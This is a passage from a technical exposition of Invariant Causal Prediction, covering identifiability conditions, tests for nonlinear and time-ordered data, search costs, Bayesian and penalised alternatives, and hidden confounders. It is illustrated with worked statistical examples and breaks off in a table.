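Merging environments increases power by giving each one more observations, but it can average out the differences that ICP relies on. Suppose an analyst has environments B and C from the three-variable example and a third environment D, in which the variance of $X_1$ and the noise variance of $X_2$ are both 2.5, the average of their values in B and C. ICP returns $\{X_1\}$ when the three are kept separate. If the analyst merges equal amounts of data from B and C, the mixture has the same means, variances and correlations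 as D. The linear tests then find no difference between the mixture and D, so ICP returns the empty set.

Peters and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how to group the environments, and keeping them separate if each has enough data. Analysts can instead try several groupings and correct for the number tried. If they test three groupings, each at level $\alpha/3$, the chance that any output contains a false cause is at most $\alpha$, so they can report every variable found under any of the groupings.

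### Conditions for recovering every parent

For linear Gaussian models without hidden variables, Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify all the parents if the data include an undisturbed environment and one of the following:

- **Separate do-interventions.** For each variable other than the target, some environment fixes that variable alone, at a value different from its usual mean.
- **Separate noise interventions.** For each variable other than the target, some environment scales or shifts the noise of that variable alone. A random scaling factor $A$ must satisfy $E(A^2) \neq 1$, or the noise variance stays the same and a test that compares variances can miss the change.
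- **Simultaneous noise interventions.** A single further environment changes the noise of every variable except the target, by independent random factors or shifts. The coefficients in the other variables' equations may change too.

With twelve predictors, intervening on each one separately requires thirteen environments, while intervening on all of them at once requires two. Simultaneous interventions also suit experiments in which researchers can't control exactly which variables they change. Peters and colleagues give the example of deleting a gene, which can also disturb other genes.

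These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and sometimes one intervention on one variable is enough. The youngest parent is one with no directed path to any other parent. If every other parent has an arrow to the youngest parent, intervening on the youngest alone identifies all of the parents. This holds generically, meaning with probability one if the nonzero coefficients and variances are drawn from a continuous distribution.

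For example, let $P = \varepsilon_P$, $Q = P + \varepsilon_Q$ and $Y = P + Q + \varepsilon_Y$, with all noise variances equal to 1. Both $P$ and $Q$ are parents of $Y$, and $Q$ is the youngest parent. The table gives regression coefficients, with residual variances in brackets, when a second environment raises one noise variance to 4.

| Set | Undisturbed | Noise of $Q$ raised | Noise of $P$ raised |
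|---|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | none (6.00) | none (9.00) | none (18.00) |
| $\{P\}$ | 2.00 (2.00) | 2.00 (5.00) | 2.00 (2.00) |
| $\{Q\}$ | 1.50 (1.50) | 1.20 (1.80) | 1.80 (1.80) |
| $\{P, Q\}$ | 1.00, 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00, 1.00 (1.00) | 1.00, 1.00 (1.00) |

If the environment changes $Q$, the only invariant set is $\{P, Q\}$, so ICP finds both parents. The set must include $Q$ because the environment acts on it, but $Q$ is a collider on the path $E \to Q \leftarrow P \to Y$. Conditioning on $Q$ opens that path, so the set must also include $P$ to close it. If the environment changes $P$ instead, $\{P\}$ and $\{P, Q\}$ are both invariant, so ICP finds only $P$.

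Mogensen and colleagues turned this into an exact formula. Write $\mathrm{PA}$ for parents, $\mathrm{AN}$ for ancestors, and $\mathrm{CH}(E)$ for the variables that the environment changes directly. Assuming faithfulness and no hidden variables, the identifiable causal predictors are

$$\mathrm{PA}(Y) \cap \big(\mathrm{CH}(E) \cup \mathrm{PA}(\mathrm{AN}(Y) \cap \mathrm{CH}(E))\big).$$

ICP can identify a parent of the target if the environments change that parent directly, or if they change another ancestor of the target that the parent directly causes. In the chain $U \to W \to Y$ with changes only in $U$, the parent $W$ meets neither condition, so the output is empty.

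The choice of candidate variables also affects what ICP can identify. Mogensen and colleagues note that restricting the candidates to the target's Markov boundary (its parents, its children and the children's other parents) never loses a parent that ICP could otherwise identify, and sometimes lets it identify more. In this chain the boundary is $\{W\}$, and ICP returns $W$ when $U$ is excluded from the candidates.

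### When effects cancel

Intervening on every parent is not enough if effects cancel exactly. Peters and colleagues return to the model $X_2 = \varepsilon_2$, $X_3 = -X_2 + \varepsilon_3$ and $Y = X_2 + X_3 + \varepsilon_Y$, in which $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_3$ have the same distribution, and add two do-interventions:

| Environment | $X_2$ | $X_3$ | $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | $\varepsilon_2$ | $-\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3$ | $\varepsilon_3 + \varepsilon_Y$ |
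| $X_2$ fixed at 0 | $0$ | $\varepsilon_3$ | $\varepsilon_3 + \varepsilon_Y$ |
| $X_3$ fixed at 0 | $\varepsilon_2$ | $0$ | $\varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_Y$ |

$Y$ has the same distribution in all three environments, so the empty set passes the invariance test and the output is empty, even though the experimenter has intervened on both parents.

The theorem excludes this case because both interventions fix a variable at its usual mean, zero. Fixing $X_3$ at 1 would solve the problem, since the mean of $Y$ would be 1 in that environment and only $\{X_2, X_3\}$ would pass. Fixing $X_2$ at another value would not help, because its direct effect on $Y$ and its effect through $X_3$ cancel at every value.

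Exact cancellation is unlikely, but near cancellation reduces statistical power. If the coefficient of $X_2$ in the equation for $X_3$ were −0.9 and all noise variances were 1, the variance of $Y$ would be 2.01 in the undisturbed data and 2.00 in the other two environments. Detecting that difference would take more than a million observations per environment.

### Changing only the effects of the target

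If the environments change only descendants of the target, such as C in the three-variable example, the target's distribution stays the same, so the empty set passes and ICP identifies no parent. Such changes can only rule variables out. *Active Invariant Causal Prediction* proves that if an environment intervenes directly on a child of the target, no stable set contains that child or any of its descendants.

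### Minimal invariant sets

Patel describes the whole family of invariant sets when the environments differ enough. If nobody intervenes on the target, and two further conditions hold, the invariant sets are exactly those that contain all the target's parents and none of its descendants. The conditions are:

- **Descendant activation.** For every set that contains a descendant of the target, the target's conditional distribution given that set differs between some pair of environments.
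- **Parent activation.** The same is true of every set that leaves out a parent.

Adding any non-descendant of the target to its parents gives another invariant set, since the added variable carries no further information about the target. The parents are still the unique minimal invariant set, because every other invariant set contains them.

The two conditions nearly assume this result, since they require the unwanted sets to be non-invariant. Separating them is still useful because ICP needs only parent activation. If every set that omits a parent is non-invariant, then every invariant set contains all the parents, and so does their intersection. In the three-variable example, changing only the cause leaves $\{X_1, X_2\}$ invariant, which violates descendant activation, but ICP still returns $\{X_1\}$.

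Patel suggests that parent activation holds if some environment shifts each parent's distribution given the other parents, and if effects do not cancel. These conditions are not quite sufficient, because in the chain $U \to W \to Y$, a change in $U$ shifts the distribution of $W$, but $\{U\}$ is invariant even though it omits $W$, the parent of $Y$. Direct interventions on each parent avoid this problem.

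When parent activation fails, several minimal invariant sets can exist, such as $\{U\}$ and $\{W\}$ in this chain. Their number can grow exponentially. If ten separate two-variable chains lead from the environment to the target, any choice of one variable per chain is a minimal invariant set, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such sets.

Patel checked the theorem on eight simulated models, each with eight candidates and three parents. At a sample size of 1,000, the test accepted the parents, accepted them with any one non-descendant added, and rejected every set that contained only some of the parents. Getting all the decisions right at once was harder. The test accepted the parents and rejected every smaller set in three of the eight models at a sample size of 500, and in seven at 2,000.

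In a larger simulation with 1,000 candidates and four parents, Patel compared reporting the smallest accepted set with reporting the intersection of all accepted sets. At a sample size of 2,000, the smallest set contained an average of 0.62 false causes, while the intersection contained none. A single small set accepted by mistake can determine which set is reported as the smallest. When no environment changed the parents, the intersection was nearly always empty, as the theory predicts.

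In *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables*, Borriero, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) choose among the accepted sets using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra variables. In a simulation with eight candidates and two targets, this method recovered the right parents in 92% of 50 runs. However, the criterion removes only variables that don't improve the fit. If the environments leave an effect of the target undisturbed, a set that includes that effect can pass the test and fit better than the parents alone.

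*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proposes selecting the largest invariant set instead, ignoring variables that add nothing to the prediction. This method needs environments that change the effect $X_2$, whereas ICP needs environments that change the cause $X_1$. When only $X_2$ changes, the invariant sets are $\emptyset$ and $\{X_1\}$, so the method correctly selects $\{X_1\}$, while ICP returns the empty set. When only $X_1$ changes, the method wrongly selects $\{X_1, X_2\}$.

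Gu and colleagues prove that their approach recovers the parents if the environments disturb every child of the target that has no other child of the target among its ancestors. If the environments leave some of these children undisturbed, the method can report those children as causes. ICP would exclude them, so it is the safer choice for anyone unsure which variables the environments have disturbed.

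### Choosing the next experiment

In *Active Invariant Causal Prediction*, an experimenter intervenes on one variable per round, then reruns ICP on the sets that are still accepted. With $T$ planned rounds, each run uses level $\alpha/T$, which keeps the overall chance of naming a false cause at or below $\alpha$.

A direct intervention on a parent puts that parent in every stable set, so the aim is to reach the parents early. The paper proposes three rules for narrowing the choice, which the experimenter can combine:

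- **Markov rule:** intervene only on variables in the estimated Markov boundary.
- **Empty-set rule:** if an intervention leaves the target's distribution unchanged, never intervene on that variable again, since it is probably not an ancestor.
- **Ratio rule:** for the current round, skip any variable that appears in fewer than half of the accepted sets.

The experimenter also skips variables that belong to every accepted set, and picks at random from the rest.

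In simulations with 300 linear models, the empty-set rule worked well at 10, 100 and 1,000 observations per intervention. The Markov rule improved quickly at first but often stalled because the estimated boundary missed some parents, so the experimenter never intervened on them. Choosing at random was slower but more robust over 50 rounds. With weaker interventions, it eventually outperformed the empty-set rule, which can permanently discard a true parent if the test lacks power. An experimenter should therefore drop a variable only after a strong intervention on it.

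The paper also compared active ICP with ABCD, a Bayesian method for choosing experiments. ABCD came closer to the true parents in the first few rounds but kept including false causes in its output. Active ICP often returned nothing at first, then approached full recovery by round 50 while keeping its error rate below the chosen level.

None of the three rules searches for the youngest parent, although intervening on that parent can reveal several parents at once. According to the paper, nobody yet knows how to recognise such opportunities from the accepted sets.

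Some later work chooses experiments to learn the whole causal graph. The algorithm in *Adaptive Online Experimental Design for Causal Discovery* (2024) picks each intervention based on the results so far and stops once confidence in the graph reaches a chosen level. *Near-Optimal Experiment Design in Linear non-Gaussian Cyclic Models* (2025) covers systems with feedback loops and selects interventions by the expected number of candidate graphs remaining afterward.

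Learning the whole graph can take many more experiments than finding one variable's parents. According to *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026), earlier work showed that intervening separately on all variables but one is enough to identify a graph without cycles. The paper proves that when there may be hidden variables or selection of cases, intervening on every variable is enough to determine the graph it aims to recover, and that for some graphs, intervening on fewer variables leaves more than one possible graph.

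## Choosing a test and a search for nonlinear, sequential and large data

Methods I and II assume that the target is a linear function of its causes. When it isn't, ICP can report a false cause, and more data makes the mistake more likely. Heinze-Deml and colleagues give an example in which the environment $E$ shifts $X_1$, and the noise terms are independent and Gaussian with equal variances:

$$X_1 = E + \eta_1, \qquad Y = X_1 + \tfrac12 X_1^2 + \eta_Y, \qquad X_2 = \tfrac12 X_1^2 - X_1 + Y + \eta_2.$$

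Substituting the second equation into the third gives $X_2 = X_1^2 + \eta_Y + \eta_2$, so $Y = X_1 + \tfrac12 X_2 + \tfrac12(\eta_Y - \eta_2)$. The last term is independent of both predictors, because $\eta_Y - \eta_2$ is uncorrelated with $\eta_Y + \eta_2$. A linear regression on $\{X_1, X_2\}$ therefore has the same coefficients and noise in every environment, and no other set has this property. With enough data, a linear test accepts only $\{X_1, X_2\}$, so ICP selects $X_2$ as a cause of the target when it is actually an effect. This example requires finely tuned functions. In a second example from the same paper, linear ICP selects an indirect cause, which is a milder error.

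### Invariance without a linear model

Without a regression model, the hypothesis is simply the definition of invariance:

$$H_{0,S}: \quad Y \perp E \mid X_S .$$

The rest of ICP and the proof of its guarantee stay the same, provided the test has the right level at the true set.

One group of tests uses residuals. The invariant residual distribution test fits one flexible regression of $Y$ on $X_S$ to the pooled data, then checks whether the residuals have the same distribution in every environment. It is the nonlinear counterpart of Method II and has two weaknesses.

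- It assumes that the noise has the same spread at all predictor values. If recovery times vary more among severe injuries, and one hospital sees more of those, the residuals there spread more widely even though the mechanism is the same. The test may then reject the true set.
- It can miss a relation that reverses. In an example from *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, $Y = X + \varepsilon$ in the first half of the data and $Y = -X + \varepsilon$ in the second. The pooled slope is about zero, so the residuals are simply $Y$, which has the same distribution in both halves. Checking whether residuals correlate with predictors within each environment exposes the reversal.

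Other tests address the conditional independence more directly. A kernel test checks for general forms of dependence between $Y$ and $E$ given $X_S$. Another approach checks whether adding $Y$ to $X_S$ improves predictions of the environment. The reverse approach checks whether adding $E$ to $X_S$ improves predictions of $Y$, but it can't detect an environment that changes only the noise variance, because the best prediction of $Y$ stays the same. A quantile test estimates several conditional quantiles of $Y$ from the pooled data and checks whether the share of observations above each one differs between environments. It doesn't require constant noise variance, and it misses changes in variance only in carefully balanced cases.

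Heinze-Deml and colleagues compared these tests on simulated nonlinear data from a graph with six variables, taking each variable in turn as the target. All the tests kept the rate of false causes close to or below the nominal level of 0.05. The most consistent was a residual distribution test, which fits a sum of smooth curves, then uses Levene's test to compare the residuals' spread across environments and a Wilcoxon test to compare their location. This test requires discrete environments, so for a continuous environment variable, such as temperature, Heinze-Deml and colleagues suggest a residual prediction test, which checks whether the scaled residuals still depend on the environment or the predictors.

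Power was low. Each output's score was its overlap with the true parents, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match. The best scores were about a third for a target with one parent and about a tenth for a target with three. For one target, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 5,000 observations made recovery worse, because small errors in the fitted curves became statistically significant and the tests rejected the true set too often. The false-cause rate can fail to reveal this problem, because ICP often returns an empty set or a few of the true parents after wrongly rejecting the true set.

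If the relations are linear, a linear test should have more power than a nonlinear one. Analysts who are unsure can halve $\alpha$ to allow for two attempts, then start with linear ICP and switch to a nonlinear version if the linear one rejects every set.

### Why every such test needs assumptions

No conditional independence test works for all continuous data. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that, at any sample size, a test that rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ under every continuous distribution where the independence holds also rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ under every continuous distribution where it fails. Such a test is no better than rejecting at random with probability $\alpha$.

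The theorem requires continuous conditioning variables, but the other two variables can be discrete. It therefore applies when ICP compares a target's conditional distributions between two environments.

The proof works by encoding one variable in another. Suppose two hospitals record the severity of each injury, and each writes its own number into the tenth decimal place. The severities hardly change, but they now determine the hospital label $E$ exactly, so $Y$ is independent of $E$ given the altered severity. A test that usually rejects this hypothesis on the original data will usually reject it on the altered data too, even though it is now true. Shah and Peters show that for any test with power, some alteration of this kind makes the test reject a true hypothesis more often than its level allows.

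Nonlinear ICP's guarantee relies on an assumption about how the target depends on the predictors. For example, it rules out recovery depending on the tenth decimal place of severity, which nobody expects in practice. Testing the empty set does not need this assumption because it involves no conditioning. If the observations are independent, shuffling the environment labels gives a valid test.

Shah and Peters propose a test whose assumptions are easier to judge, the generalised covariance measure. For two environments coded 0 and 1, it works as follows:

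1. Regress $Y$ on $X_S$ and, separately, $E$ on $X_S$, by any method.
2. For each observation $i$, multiply the two residuals to get $R_i$.
3. Compute $T = \sqrt{n}\,\bar R / \mathrm{sd}(R)$ and compare it with a standard normal distribution.

The test is valid for large samples if the noise meets some mild conditions and the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. The product shrinks fast enough if each error shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt n$, which is achievable for reasonably smooth functions of one variable but harder when $S$ is large. The noise variance need not be constant. With more than two environments, a version of the test uses the largest of several such statistics.

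The measure detects only differences that remain after averaging over the predictors. It misses a change in noise variance alone and the reversed slope above, where the environment raises $Y$ at positive values of $X$ and lowers it equally at negative ones.

### Data ordered in time

Economic and industrial data often come as one long series without labelled environments. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* warns against splitting such a series into environments at detected change points. A detector that uses all the variables may react to effects of the target, and the resulting split can invalidate ICP's guarantee. Restricting the detector to the target avoids this problem but may miss changes in the predictors that ICP could have used.

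The paper instead tests directly for change over time. A set $S$ is invariant if

$$Y_t = \mu + X_t^S\beta + \varepsilon_t \quad \text{for all } t,$$

with the same $\mu$ and $\beta$ throughout, and errors that are independent draws from one Gaussian distribution and independent of $X_t^S$. The test has four steps:

1. Regress $Y$ on $X^S$ over the whole series, and divide the vector of residuals by its length. If $S$ is invariant, the distribution of these scaled residuals depends only on the observed predictors, because the unknown coefficients and noise variance have dropped out.
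2. Cut the series into blocks using a grid of possible change points. Within each block, regress the scaled residuals on the predictors.
3. Compare the coefficients and residual variances for many pairs of blocks, and take the largest difference (or the sum of the differences) as the test statistic.
4. Simulate Gaussian noise many times, turn it into scaled residuals in the same way, and recompute the statistic. Reject $S$ if the observed statistic exceeds all but a fraction $\alpha$ of the simulated ones.

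Because the simulation repeats all the block comparisons, it accounts for how many there are and how they overlap. The test has the correct level with any statistic, so an analyst who expects gradual drift can use a statistic that fits a smooth curve to the residuals over time. The grid doesn't have to contain the true change points, though a poor grid reduces the test's power.

This test can also find causes that act within a single time step. Granger causality, the usual approach for time series, tests whether past values of one variable improve predictions of another, so it cannot determine which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. ICP sometimes can, but only if the system changes over time.

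Autocorrelation in the predictors does no harm, since the test makes no assumption about how they evolve, but autocorrelation in the errors can make the test reject the true set too often. If successive errors have a correlation of 0.5 that fades geometrically with distance, the mean error in a long block has three times the variance it would have with independent errors. A test that assumes independence and compares two such means at a nominal level of 0.05 will reject the true set about 26% of the time. Longer series do not help, because the factor of three remains. Methods I and II have the same problem when they are applied to time series.

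The usual remedy is to add past values of the target and the predictors to the regression until the remaining errors look independent. The paper extends its test to such models. These past values are also candidate causes, which enlarges the search.

### The cost of searching every set

At a millisecond per test, testing every set of predictors takes 17 minutes with 20 candidates, 12 days with 30 and 35 years with 40. Limiting sets to at most three predictors leaves 10,701 sets for 40 candidates, which take 11 seconds. Screening shortens the list of candidates first, often with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero. A shortlist of ten leaves 1,024 sets to test, however long the original list was.

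Both shortcuts can invalidate the guarantee because they can leave the true set of direct causes untested. Suppose $U$ causes $P$ and $Q$, which both cause $Y$, and the environments change only $U$. Then $\{U\}$ and $\{P, Q\}$ are both invariant, so full ICP returns the empty set. If the analyst tests only single variables, $\{U\}$ is the only set that passes, and ICP reports $U$ as a direct cause. The same happens if screening drops $Q$, since the accepted sets are then $\{U\}$ and $\{U, P\}$.

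A size limit must therefore be at least the number of parents, and screening must keep every parent. Screening doesn't have to remove the target's effects, because ICP is meant to exclude them. If screening drops a parent with probability at most $\delta$, the chance of reporting a false cause is at most $\alpha + \delta$, even if the screening and the tests use the same data.

The mistake in this example is mild, since $U$ is at least an ancestor of $Y$. More generally, the smallest accepted set is minimally invariant, so by the result of Mogensen and colleagues it contains only ancestors of $Y$, assuming faithfulness, no hidden variables and a test that makes no errors.

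Keeping every parent is difficult because the lasso selects variables that predict well, and effects of the target often predict it better than its causes do. In simulations with 450 candidates, Wu and colleagues used the lasso to choose ten variables before running ICP. ICP almost never recovered the exact set of causes, mainly because the lasso had left some out. With many environments, ICP more often rejected every set, so the analyst can at least tell that something is wrong. This was a severe test of screening because there could be as many as ten true causes and the lasso kept only ten variables.

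### What has been proved about the search

A better algorithm is unlikely to avoid exponential running time in general. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, study a simplified problem with two environments and unlimited data, so the covariances among the predictors and between each predictor and the target are known exactly. The task is to decide whether any set of predictors has the same nonzero vector of least-squares coefficients in both environments.

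They prove that this problem is NP-hard. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

The proof translates a known hard problem, 3SAT, into a search for invariant sets. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses, each with three terms, such as "$v_1$ or $v_2$ or not $v_3$". Seven of the eight possible assignments to a clause's variables satisfy it. For $k$ clauses, the construction uses $7k + 1$ predictors, one for each satisfying assignment of each clause and one extra that forces an invariant set to include exactly one assignment per clause. The covariances in the second environment rule out contradictory choices. Each invariant set then corresponds to exactly one solution of the 3SAT problem.

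The problem remains hard even when the environments differ enough to identify the answer, though under a slightly weaker notion of hardness that allows randomised reductions. Approximating the answer is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find coefficients for $d$ predictors whose predictions come within a squared error of $1/(20d)$ of the target's total variance. In the worst case, examining every set below a certain size gives no information about larger sets.

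These are worst-case results, so typical datasets may be easier. They concern finding an invariant set rather than computing the intersection that ICP reports. The formula by Mogensen and colleagues gives that intersection quickly when the causal graph is known.

### A penalty in place of a search

Gu and colleagues also propose a regression that avoids the search by penalising unstable predictors. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

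1. For each predictor $j$, regress $Y$ on $X_j$ alone, once in each environment and once on the pooled data.
2. Calculate a weight $w_j$ that measures how much the single-environment predictions differ from the pooled one. It is zero if the slope is the same everywhere.
3. Choose the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\tfrac12 \times \text{(average squared error over environments)} \; + \; \gamma \sum_j w_j\,|\beta_j| .$$

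Each predictor is scaled to have pooled variance 1. At $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary regression on the pooled data, and a larger $\gamma$ shrinks the coefficients of unstable predictors.

In the two-hospital example, the slope on the cause $X_1$ is 1 in both hospitals, so its weight is zero. The slope on the effect $X_2$ is 0.89 in one hospital and 0.56 in the other, so its weight is 0.32. In the original units, the coefficients on $X_1$ and $X_2$ are 0.68 and 0.32 at $\gamma = 0$, 0.84 and 0.16 at $\gamma = 2/3$, and 1 and 0 for $\gamma \ge 4/3$. Intermediate values of $\gamma$ may be useful for prediction if future hospitals resemble the present ones.

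This version is guaranteed to work only if the target's parents are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. In the earlier model, $P$ causes $Q$ and both cause $Y$ with coefficients of 1. When the second environment raises the noise of $Q$, the slope on $Q$ alone falls from 1.5 to 1.2, so the method penalises $Q$ even though it is a parent. The slope on $P$ alone is 2 in both environments, so with a large $\gamma$ the method drops $Q$ and gives $P$ a coefficient of 2. A second setting, $k$, allows more computation to improve the weights, but the most general version again takes exponential time.

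The method has no equivalent of the significance level $\alpha$, so it does not limit the chance of naming a false cause. Like the search for the largest invariant set, it also keeps effects of the target that the environments do not disturb.

Neural methods make a similar trade-off. Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, give each predictor a weight between 0 and 1 and use a diffusion model to search for good combinations. Their score adds the average prediction loss to a multiple of its variance across environments. Because they train a separate predictor in each environment, a relation whose slope reverses can have the same loss in every environment and incur no variance penalty. They also use ICP-based scores to guide the search, but they treat invariance as a preference and don't test for it.

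### A probability for each set

The Bayesian method of Wu and colleagues replaces accepting or rejecting sets with a probability for each one. The analyst first chooses a prior $p(S)$, for example equal probability for every set up to a certain size. For each set $S$, the method then fits a model of $Y$ given $X_S$ in each environment, $\hat p_e$, and another to the pooled data, $\hat g$. The posterior probability is

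$$p(S \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; p(S) \prod_{e}\prod_{i} \frac{\hat g(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei,S})}{\hat p_e(y_{ei} \mid x_{ei,S})} .$$

If $S$ is invariant, the pooled model fits almost as well as the separate ones and the product stays fairly close to 1. Otherwise the product shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. In the three-variable example with 200 observations each from environments A and B, the expected log of the product is about 8.5 lower for $\{X_2\}$ than for $\{X_1\}$, a factor of roughly 5,000. Method II would usually accept both sets at that sample size.

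With enough data and environments, the posterior concentrates on the true set if the prior allows it, the models are adequate and only one set is invariant. The last condition often fails. With A and B, $\{X_1\}$ and $\{X_1, X_2\}$ are both invariant, so the posterior divides its probability between them, however large the sample. $X_1$ gets a probability near 1, and $X_2$ gets one somewhere between 0 and 1. An analyst who reports every variable above 0.5 may name $X_2$ as a cause, whereas ICP would leave it out with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

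The exact calculation still has to evaluate every set of variables. For larger problems, a variational version gives each variable its own inclusion probability and adjusts these probabilities by gradient ascent to approximate the posterior. Because it treats the variables as independent, it is poor at representing cases where exactly one of two variables belongs in the set, as with the two child mortality rates in the fertility study.

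In the simulations with 450 candidates, the variational version recovered the exact set in nearly all runs once there were enough environments, while methods that relied on screening almost always failed. On yeast data with 6,169 candidate genes per target, it correctly predicted 371 cases in which deleting one gene would alter another's activity, compared with 67 for ICP after screening. It also had the highest precision of the methods compared. These results are good evidence for using it to choose which experiments to run, though any particular finding could still be wrong.

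### Looking for ancestors instead

Invariant ancestry search, developed by Mogensen and colleagues, is a method for finding variables that affect the target directly or through other variables. In the chain $U \to W \to Y$ with changes only in $U$, ICP returns nothing, while ancestry search returns both $U$ and $W$. The ancestry result is more useful to someone looking for any way to influence $Y$, but it doesn't identify which variable acts directly.

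To check that an invariant set is minimal, it is enough to confirm that removing any one variable breaks invariance. With a perfect test, the union of the minimal sets is also invariant, so unlike ICP's output, it can always be used to build a stable predictor. If the search is limited to sets below a certain size, all reported variables are still guaranteed to be ancestors, but the search may find fewer of them.

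The guarantee holds only in large samples and depends on the test's power. With ten candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$, each set is already tested at a level of about 0.00005, which reduces that power. If the test only just rejects the empty set, the environments probably have a weak effect, and the output deserves little trust.

### Matching methods to data

| Data or question | Method | What the result depends on |
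|---|---|---|
| Linear relations, labelled environments, up to about 20 candidates | Linear ICP | Correct linear model, independent observations |
| Nonlinear relations, labelled environments | ICP with a residual distribution test, plus a check for correlation between residuals and predictors | Accurate regression, noise of constant spread |
| Nonlinear relations, noise of varying spread | ICP with a quantile test or the generalised covariance measure | Accurate regressions; the covariance measure misses changes that average out |
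| Continuous environment variable | ICP with a residual prediction test | A regression flexible enough to fit the true relation |
| Time series without labelled environments | ICP with the scaled-residual test | Linear model, independent Gaussian errors once lags are included |
| Many candidates, few likely causes | Screening, then ICP | Screening that keeps every parent |
| Many candidates, several varied environments | Variational Bayesian method | One invariant set, adequate models; no limit on false causes |
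| Prediction in environments similar to the present ones | Weighted penalty | Choice of $\gamma$; no limit on false causes |
| Any cause, direct or indirect | Invariant ancestry search | Large samples, a test with high power |

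## Violated assumptions, and the method's record on real data

ICP's guarantee holds because the test rarely rejects the set of the target's true causes. If an assumption fails, that set may no longer be invariant, and $\alpha$ no longer limits the chance of reporting a false cause. If no other set passes the test, ICP returns an empty set. Otherwise it may report indirect causes or, at worst, effects of the target.

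### Why the damage is often limited

Peters and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, ICP reports only ancestors of the target even when there are hidden confounders. They assume a graph without cycles, faithfulness, a test that can detect any kind of dependence, and an environment node $E$ that no other variable affects.

If an invariant set contains variables that are not ancestors of $Y$, at least one of them, $W$, has no directed path to any other member of the set. Removing $W$ could only open a path that leaves $W$ along an outgoing arrow. Such a path cannot follow the arrows all the way to $Y$, because $W$ is not an ancestor of $Y$, or to $E$, because nothing affects $E$. It must therefore reach a collider that is a descendant of $W$. Neither that collider nor its descendants are in the set, so the path stays closed and the smaller set is still invariant. Repeating this leaves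 an invariant set that contains only ancestors of $Y$, and ICP's intersection lies inside it.

For example, suppose two clinics prescribe different doses of a drug. The prescribed dose affects the dose that patients take, which affects recovery. An unrecorded trait, conscientiousness, affects both the dose taken and recovery. The dose taken is a collider, so it is not an invariant set on its own. The prescribed dose forms an invariant set both alone and together with the dose taken. ICP therefore reports the prescribed dose, which is an indirect cause of recovery.

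### Hidden variables

A hidden cause of the target is harmless if it is unrelated to the observed causes and has the same distribution in every environment, because it then only adds to the noise. Problems arise when it is related to the observed causes or its distribution changes between environments.

The earlier model with two parents, $Q = P + \varepsilon_Q$ and $Y = P + Q + \varepsilon_Y$, shows the first problem if nobody records $P$. Raising the noise variance of $Q$ from 1 to 4 changes both the slope of $Y$ on $Q$ and the variance of $Y$, so both available sets, $\{Q\}$ and $\emptyset$, fail the test. The output is then empty, even though $Q$ is a cause of $Y$.

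Peters and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis for such cases. It drops the requirement that the noise be independent of the predictors:

$$H_{0,S}^{\text{hidden}}:\ \text{for some } \gamma \text{ that is zero outside } S,\ \ Y^e - X^e\gamma \text{ has the same distribution in every } e.$$

In the example,

$$Y - \gamma Q = (2-\gamma)P + (1-\gamma)\varepsilon_Q + \varepsilon_Y.$$

Only $\varepsilon_Q$ differs between the environments, and it disappears only at $\gamma = 1$. So $\{Q\}$ passes with its true coefficient, the empty set fails, and ICP reports $Q$. The usual guarantee holds if the target is linear in its observed causes and the environments change neither the hidden variables nor the target's own noise.

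The environment acts here as an instrument. Two-stage least squares, the standard method for using an instrument, predicts $X$ from the instrument and then regresses $Y$ on that prediction. The method requires the instrument to change the mean of $X$, and with a two-valued instrument it can handle only one predictor. In the example, the mean of $Q$ is zero in both environments, so two-stage least squares provides no information, whereas the test of the weaker hypothesis uses the change in variance. Peters and colleagues prove that two environments can identify any number of causes if one of them adds independent noise to the predictors in every direction.

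Under the weaker hypothesis, regression no longer gives the right $\gamma$, and searching a grid of possible values takes time exponential in the number of predictors. More sets also pass the test, which can shrink the output. In the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ with changes only in $X_1$, ordinary ICP returns $\{X_1\}$. Under the weaker hypothesis, $\{X_2\}$ also passes because $Y - X_2 = -\varepsilon_2$ in every environment, so the output is empty.

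A related estimator, the causal Dantzig, avoids the grid by assuming that environments differ through additive shifts. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues, 2026) gives its solution for two environments as $\beta = G_\Delta^{-1} Z_\Delta$, where $G_\Delta$ and $Z_\Delta$ are the differences between the environments in $E[XX^\top]$ and $E[XY]$, respectively. In the example, the variance of $Q$ rises from 2 to 5 and its covariance with $Y$ from 3 to 6, so $\beta = 3/3 = 1$, the true coefficient. The matrix $G_\Delta$ is invertible only if the environments differ in every direction of the predictors.

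The hidden-variable version of ICP is a poor default when there is no confounding. Wu and colleagues simulated data with ten candidate causes and no hidden variables. With 20 environments, ordinary ICP nearly always recovered the exact set of causes, while the hidden-variable version did much worse and more often named false causes. The gap may be because their environments also changed coefficients, while practical versions of the hidden-variable method typically allow only shifts.

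### Interventions on the target

If an environment changes the target's equation or noise, $E$ points directly at $Y$ and no set of predictors can separate them. With unlimited data, the test rejects every set and the method returns the empty set.

Finite samples are a more serious problem. One example is the chain $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$ with all noise variances equal to 1, plus an added environment that doubles the noise variance of $Y$. The table lists the residual variances under Method II and the approximate number of observations per environment needed for an 80% chance of rejection at $\alpha = 0.05$.

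| Set | Undisturbed | Noise of $Y$ doubled | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\emptyset$ | 2.00 | 3.00 | 270 |
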